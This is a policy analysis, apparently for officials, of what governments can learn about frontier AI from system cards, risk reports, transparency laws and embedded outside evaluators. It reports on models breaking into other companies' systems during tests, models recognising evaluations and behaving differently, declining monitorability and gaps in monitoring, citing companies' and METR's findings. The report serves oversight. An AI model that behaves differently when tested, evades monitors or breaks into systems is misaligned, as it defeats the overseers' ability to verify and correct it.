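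A company may avoid examining its own practices if it will have to publish what it finds. The same incentive appears in economic models where a sender chooses not to learn bad news. Confidential reporting weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a regulator can harm a company more than bad publicity can.

The paper prioritises four disclosures as valuable and easy to provide: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and how much human review the training system gets. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Even 90 days is a long time, given how quickly OpenAI's internal use of agents has grown.

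OpenAI's September figures on its agents already cover part of the usage category, but nobody outside the company can confirm them. The same would be true of most of the proposed reports. A developer could understate what its internal models can do, and readers would have nothing to check the report against.

### Reading one system card

Officials can learn a lot from a good system card, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra. The table lists three findings on how Astra compares with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, taken from the card and OpenAI's accompanying safety overview.

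| What OpenAI reports | What an official can learn | What the finding alone doesn't tell her | What she can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour | Astra seems to behave better on OpenAI's own kind of work | How many flags there were, and what the worst one was for | The result, because the tasks are internal and she can't rerun them |
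| OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools for outside customers | The safeguard exists, and OpenAI accepts a significant computing cost to run it | How much misbehaviour the monitoring misses | Whether it works as OpenAI describes |
| Astra's "monitorability" has decreased | Overseers have a harder job with this model than with the last | How much harm could follow | The size of the decrease |

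The third finding affects how to interpret the first. If Astra is harder to monitor, flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. We can't tell from these findings how much of the fall this explains. An official who read only the first finding would be more reassured than one who read both.

The third finding is also the most credible, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. OpenAI also discusses in the card how evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) limits what the alignment results can show. A careful official can therefore learn from the card why she shouldn't rely on all of it.

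Outside readers cannot check some of the claims that developers publish. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To check this, a reader would need the tests, the safeguards as they were at the time and a record of what the models did. A government testing body could ask for all three, but a legislator's aide probably couldn't get them.

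Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An official who tried Fable and saw it refuse such a task would learn about the safeguards but very little about what the same model can do for a Mythos customer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the company's earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". It compares the two models and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. To examine the reasoning, an official would have to go back to the 319-page Fable 5 card.

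### Publication and knowledge

A document can answer every question on an auditor's list and still mislead. For example, an honest system card would be misleading if the model had recognised its tests and behaved differently during them. The auditor would give that card full marks, because an index records whether a company disclosed something and cannot score whether it was accurate.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for keeping some facts private. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. It also argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property, for 27 of the 100 indicators, which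 makes it hard to tell which of those facts are sensitive. However, eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think a description at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

A developer's low score for public disclosure doesn't prove that governments are uninformed. Companies give some governments access to models before release, send regulators reports in confidence and withhold material from the public versions of their risk reports. A developer could, in principle, publish nothing and still tell AISI everything, and an audit of public documents couldn't distinguish it from one that told nobody.

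Government officials can also miss information that is public. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched for information both themselves and with an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, although it also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to remove. The researchers had spent weeks searching and knew exactly what they were looking for, so a government aide with only an afternoon would miss much more unless she also used an agent.

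### Why disclosure may change little

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that disclosure rules often fail even when companies comply. At least three of the ten authors also worked on the Transparency Index, so the criticism does not come from opponents of transparency. The paper covers only rules on training data, where it identifies three fallacies.

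A required disclosure may not serve the law's purpose. California requires AI developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. If a developer says yes, a person still can't tell whether her own data was used. She would need a way to query the dataset, which no current law requires developers to provide.

A disclosure rule doesn't guarantee accurate disclosures. American regulators have struggled to police the nutrition labels on food, which advocates often compare to AI documentation. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up checking labels by random sampling. AI training data is harder to check than vitamin content, since even an expert with full use of a model usually can't tell what its developer trained it on. A company may also face a bigger lawsuit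 for admitting that it used copyrighted books than for breaking the disclosure rule.

Finally, accurate information may not change what anyone does. Americans taking out a home loan can face 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending. Customers who dislike a company's data practices may have no alternative if every good model uses similar data. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways, such as listing thousands of data sources in no useful order. When the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

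The problems of purpose and accuracy apply to frontier safety in much the same way. A law meant to make internal deployment safe might require only a published framework, and a regulator without access to the models would struggle to check a report about them. The third problem is different because rules on severe risk depend on an official who understands the disclosure and has the power to act on it, rather than on customers switching to a safer product.

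Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks is an example of such an explanation. It lets a legislator see, without comparing the two versions of OpenAI's framework, that the company weakened a commitment on government access and left the change out of its changelog.

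## How limited knowledge has shaped AI laws

Legislators often cannot describe what they want to forbid in frontier AI clearly enough to write it into law. In 2025, for example, there was no agreed way to measure how good a model was at hacking, so a statute could not specify the level of skill that would make a model's release unacceptable. Legislators instead wrote rules about things they could describe, such as how much computing power a developer uses, whether it follows its own safety plan and how soon it reports an accident.

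Modest wording in a law can come from the drafters' ignorance, but also from lobbying or a search for votes. California's recent history fits both explanations. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models didn't cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Many AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and lacked a basis in evidence. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, recommended that the state start by gathering evidence through public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The report warned against relying on what an industry volunteers,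 citing tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking for decades.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It follows much of the academics' advice and doesn't require developers to keep a model's risk below any particular level. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments modelled on SB 53, and the final law doesn't include the ban.

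### Computing power and revenue

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500m in the previous year. The RAISE Act has the same two thresholds. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other two laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

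A rule of thumb for estimating the operations in a training run is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it is trained on. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is well above the EU's threshold but only 38% of California's. To reach California's threshold, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

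An official could check this estimate against the hardware used. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips in a large training run usually run at well under half that speed. At 40%, they would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, close enough to the first estimate to put the model on the same side of both thresholds. The chip type and total hours, which Meta still disclosed for its 2025 flagship model, are therefore enough for a rough check.

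Computing power appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training ends, while the model's abilities are still unknown. But it is a poor measure of those abilities. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published.

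Fixed thresholds also go out of date as more models exceed them. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, probably only one or two models exceeded it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The *California Report* advised against relying on computing power alone, and SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

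Officials can check a company's revenue in its accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms the paperwork. However, because the test measures sales, a lab that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would stay below the $500m threshold however dangerous its model was.

### Safety plans with legal force

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines the disasters the framework must address, chiefly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1bn of damage, but the company decides which tests to run, which results would be alarming and how to respond to them.

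Suppose one developer promises to delay release if its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task in more than 5% of trials, while a rival promises only to "consider additional safeguards". Both models score 8%, and both companies release them the next day. The first company has broken the law by breaking its promise, but the second probably hasn't, as long as it can show that it considered additional safeguards. A company's lawyers would therefore favor vaguer wording in the next version of its commitments.

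Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed that developers were already weakening their frameworks. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly because developers must publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but they still decide which changes are material.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so developers now face legal consequences for making them. Officials can therefore trust specific statements somewhat more than before, although vague ones are still just as hard to disprove.

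The EU's law goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever their own frameworks promise. The AI Office could therefore, in principle, find a framework too weak. But as Kwon and Casper point out, the Code of Practice lets its signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it isn't yet clear how often it will challenge a company's choices.

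### Duties to report

When legislators couldn't set a safety standard, they mostly asked for reports instead. The laws differ in what governments receive and whether anyone can check it.

| Regime | What the government can find out | When | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company's framework; a report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Model report by the day of release; summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they threaten lives | No independent check |
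| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a register of large developers | Registration every two years; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if they threaten lives | No independent check |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus an audit | Audits every year from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | That a model will cross 10²⁵ operations; a detailed report on its risks and tests; serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of the company's knowing; report when the model goes on the market; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
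| China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | A security assessment, the test questions, the rules for labelling data and a list of blocked keywords | Before public launch | The internet regulator, which can test the service |

New York has already opened its register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. How much those audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checked only whether a company had kept its promises would pass the developer that promised to "consider additional safeguards".

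Fines vary far more than the duties do. California can seek up to $1m per violation, which is less than a year of agent use by seven median OpenAI researchers would cost at the prices outside customers pay. New York's limit is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a company with $20bn in revenue could face a fine of $600m. In China the fine for failing to file is trivial, but the regulator can suspend the service. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. California and New York have no such power under these laws, so a release could go ahead even after their officials received an alarming report.

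The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting one. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test and nobody was hurt, the break-in would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer. A developer whose models carried out several of this summer's break-ins could therefore have had no duty to report them to California.

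Legislators elsewhere have been reluctant to set standards, but China's rules do set them. The national standard behind the filing process lists 31 risks, most of them about content, beginning with material that violates "core socialist values". A company must compile at least 2,000 test questions, and its model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Chinese officials could be this precise because they had decades of experience deciding what people may publish, but they had none with models that escape from test environments. The filing rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public.

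### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has no equivalent statute. Its main instrument is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Unlike the state laws, the order bases coverage directly on what a model can do, at least in cybersecurity.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with several steps:

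1. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does so becomes a "covered frontier model".
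3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The government might therefore see a model considerably earlier than the public does. It might also get much less than 30 days, since the order sets only a maximum. The length was negotiated. A draft from May allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

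A capability test avoids the weakness of counting operations because it selects models by hacking ability, regardless of their size. Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test and keeps a list of worrying attack techniques away from hostile states, but it also means that nobody outside a small circle can tell whether the benchmark is any good. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

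The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to the concentration of authority. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, the same people who overlooked it would read the results and see nothing wrong.

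This slightly overstates the director's role, since three departments share the work of building the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision, and other agencies' right to be consulted is a weak check on it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while the agencies still make the final decisions. These centres already have staff with security clearances and don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none.

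Everything a developer does under the order is voluntary, and the text rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would have quickly blocked a licensing scheme without a statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. A company with something to hide also has a reason to stay out because, as the report notes, participants may face more probing questions about their models.

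In practice, refusing may be risky. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and later that month OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. Because of these events, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". If that is right, the government has gained leverage over developers, who lack the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally give them.

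### A framework that only companies have read

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn its outline into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it. The White House disclosed the details only to the companies at the meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

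It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AISI relies on developers for access to models before release.

This reverses the usual information gap, because the companies know the rules while most members of Congress apparently don't. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what criteria it used to assess models. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of groups from the left and right has also called for the framework to be published. Stan points out that the preview largely left out open-source developers, so the biggest companies can plan around rules that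 smaller competitors haven't seen. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret, but it is harder to see how publishing who must be asked, for how long and with what right of appeal would help an attacker.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a leaked detail of the framework, which is that it exempts models with openly downloadable weights. Once an open model is released, the government can test it as easily as anyone else, but nobody can withdraw it. Early access is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Open models have tended to trail closed ones by several months, so the exemption may do little harm at first, but it would matter more if an open model became the most capable.

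### The September pact

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them and have a board committee review the findings. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open turning the steps into law "over time".

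Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The pact therefore shares the main feature of SB 53, which is that companies choose the standards they will meet, but it lacks SB 53's fines. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another, although they see little of one another's internal work.

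The auditors could still help, since an auditor with full access would learn things that no American regulator can currently demand to know. Whether officials benefit depends on who receives the audit reports, which under the pact go to the company's own board. On 4 December the White House said that the companies would set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. A White House task force is trying to reconcile a cabinet that is "fiercely divided" over AI, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), so the government's position may change before the standards arrive.

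### Needing the facts to ask for the facts

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its authority, demands documents and then checks whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal deployment. To show that a law applies to a company, the regulator needs facts such as how much computing power the company used and what it does with the model, but it can't demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

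Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even weights from companies that develop very large models, but the department would first need to know which companies those were. The bill bans non-compliant deployment only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duties, and the department would probably find out only if an employee reported it.

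A lab could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, use it only for its own research and rely on investors' money rather than revenue. California would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so the state wouldn't require a framework or summaries of internal use from it. New York would treat it similarly. The EU's rules wouldn't apply if the lab did no business in Europe, and it could decline to take part under the federal order. No government would be entitled to an account of what the model could do, even though training it took twice the computation at which California starts regulating models.

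This problem is smaller for the best-known developers. OpenAI and Google clearly earn more than $500m a year and train models above 10²⁶ operations, so a state can establish its authority over them from public facts, but it can't establish which internal models exist. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". OpenAI's agents now work more hours than its staff, which must count as extensive use on any reading. It is much less clear when the duty begins for a new model that twenty researchers have been trying out for two weeks.

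In the EU, what a company must report about a model it uses only internally depends on whether that use counts as placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal use in the EU would count, because a company usually builds the model into a larger system for its own use, and the AI Act's preamble treats that as placing the model on the market. No court has tested this reading. The Code of Practice requires detailed model reports only for models placed on the market, so if the reading is wrong, the AI Office would see only the company's general framework and reports of any serious incidents.

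Internal models also change continuously, while developers' reporting duties depend on a schedule or on what they consider a material change. If a company treated any gain below 5% as immaterial, twenty successive gains of 4% would more than double a model's capability score without triggering an update. SB 53 allows three months between summaries of internal risk, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If OpenAI had sent a summary the day before it found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the next one on a three-month schedule would not have been due until early November, two months after the company told the public.

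Tax authorities avoid the circular problem by making people file returns whether or not they owe anything. New York's register applies the same idea to developers, though it lists companies and not their models. The EU's notification rule comes closer, because companies have to report a large model while it is still in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Such a rule takes very little expertise to enforce, and it would give officials the name of a model to ask about, the information they most lack.

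### Whether to learn before prescribing

Supporters of transparency first think a government should find out how the technology behaves before telling companies how to make it safe, a position also taken in the *California Report*. Otherwise, it risks setting bad standards. If a legislature had written a fixed safety test into law in 2023, the test would probably have covered a chatbot's answers to questions, and companies would now be spending money on a test that reveals little about agents and that some models can recognise. Disclosure also helps officials write better rules. After comparing developers' frameworks for a few years, they could see which precautions most developers already take and make them compulsory for the rest.

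This plan works only if governments learn something, and Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt that they will. California and New York will receive summaries of internal risk without the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to verify them. Even after reading three years of quarterly summaries, an official will know much less about the size of the risk than about how the summaries describe it. Illinois's audits may help, but they don't begin until 2028.

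Meanwhile, developers know that they set the standard by default, but they disagree about what should replace this arrangement. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous deployments, while Google favours an industry-backed body under federal supervision that would verify voluntary audits. Some of the companies subject to the rules think binding requirements are feasible, so it is hard to argue that nobody knows enough to write any.

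How far a knowledge gap limits legislation depends on why the gap exists. Nobody can yet say how to prove that a model that recognises when it is being tested will behave well in use, so a statutory standard for that would be guesswork. But legislators could have required developers to search their test logs for break-ins by their models within a month, or to monitor the agents that write their code, without any new science. Companies can already do these things, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins as soon as it looked. The transparency laws contain surprisingly few duties of this sort, which prescribe a procedure and leave the acceptable level of risk open. Such duties would produce better evidence for later standards.

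Another risk is that the provisional rules will become permanent. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws and Congress to then adopt them as a single national standard that overrides state laws. That would spare companies from complying with fifty versions of the same requirement. But if Congress acted soon, rules that California wrote to gather evidence would become the national standard before the first audits in Illinois had begun.

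## What evaluators and employees inside the companies have revealed

American laws on frontier AI depend heavily on companies' own reports, so officials need to know how those reports compare with the records behind them. A few outsiders have now seen both, most of them staff at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Some employees have also spoken out, and have often suffered for it.

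### Low risk, but not because of the safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was unreleased. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was low. Its previous report had put that risk at "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post explaining the 186-page August report to security specialists.

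Anthropic's argument has several layers:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring, sandboxes and code review would probably prevent some of the harm anyway.

The company also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from a pervasive misalignment it had missed.

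Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

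Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

An official who read only that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was low would miss how soon that judgment could become outdated. A better model can overcome the limits of earlier ones, so a judgment about July's models may not apply to the stronger ones that staff were describing by November.

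Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so officials should give less weight to a verdict of "low". If a test catches only 30% of dangerous models, for example, passing it does little to show that a model is safe.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and they can't tell by how much without seeing the examples.

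Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor misses is useful to an attacker. But details of a weakness are more dangerous to publish than details of a strength, so redacting public reports for security will tend to make safeguards look better than they are, even when nobody intends this.

In its February report, Anthropic put the risk from automated research at "very low". In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

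In an October study listed among METR's publications, outside researchers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest comparison between public and private wording concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

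Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's best guess, but it left out the company's doubt. A legislator who wanted to know whether AI had doubled the pace of research would have read the public version as "no" and the private one as "maybe", and those answers could lead to different laws.

METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But with access to the private report and other internal data, the evaluators thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

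METR published that review in November alongside a larger study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

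Even people with deep access couldn't determine how much of the speed-up came from AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus either. METR's subjective estimate was about 80%. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run. A government that interviewed those employees would have come away with a badly inflated idea of the company's progress, even though their answers were honest.

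### Evidence that Parliament couldn't see

METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

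Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But the two studies addressed different questions, and a question about the pace of research is harder to answer without revealing how the research works. The difference in redactions therefore isn't proof that companies are becoming more secretive.

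Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the redacted evidence. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

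Anthropic's worry about rivals has some basis. In Ding's model of safety warnings, news of a lab's progress can make a competitor speed up, and the remedy is a confidential channel to a government body. A committee of elected politicians is poorly suited to keeping secrets, and a testing body with secure premises might do better. But the committee is supposed to hold the government to account over AI, and on this subject it has less information than a nonprofit does.

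### A break-in that the first search missed

Preparing to give outsiders access can also help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, in addition to the three the company found when it first searched its old test runs. The company ran that search quickly with an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. It contained the fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January.

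Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as serious. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report disclosed another problem that Anthropic had been late to discover, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse in chemistry and biology.

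Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth break-in, because it was preparing records for an outside reviewer. Outside review can therefore help uncover problems even if the reviewer isn't especially clever.

Review can also correct a company's public account. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that METR's August investigation showed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to be "much worse" than the first announcements had implied. They are campaigners who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so a neutral reader might describe the break-in less strongly.

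### Who gets in, and on what terms

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October 2026. In mid-November OpenAI followed with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

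| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for a team of six, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| Freedom to publish | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

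Losing the veto is a real change for Anthropic, which could have blocked the October review altogether. Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. However, it can still redact information from their reports. For the November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broad power. METR started that study in August, before the new terms, so its next reports will be a better test of what "narrow" means.

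Delaying a report can leave a government as poorly informed as redacting it. If a company asked for two months to review a report on a model its staff were already using, the staff might have moved on to the model's successor by the time officials read the report.

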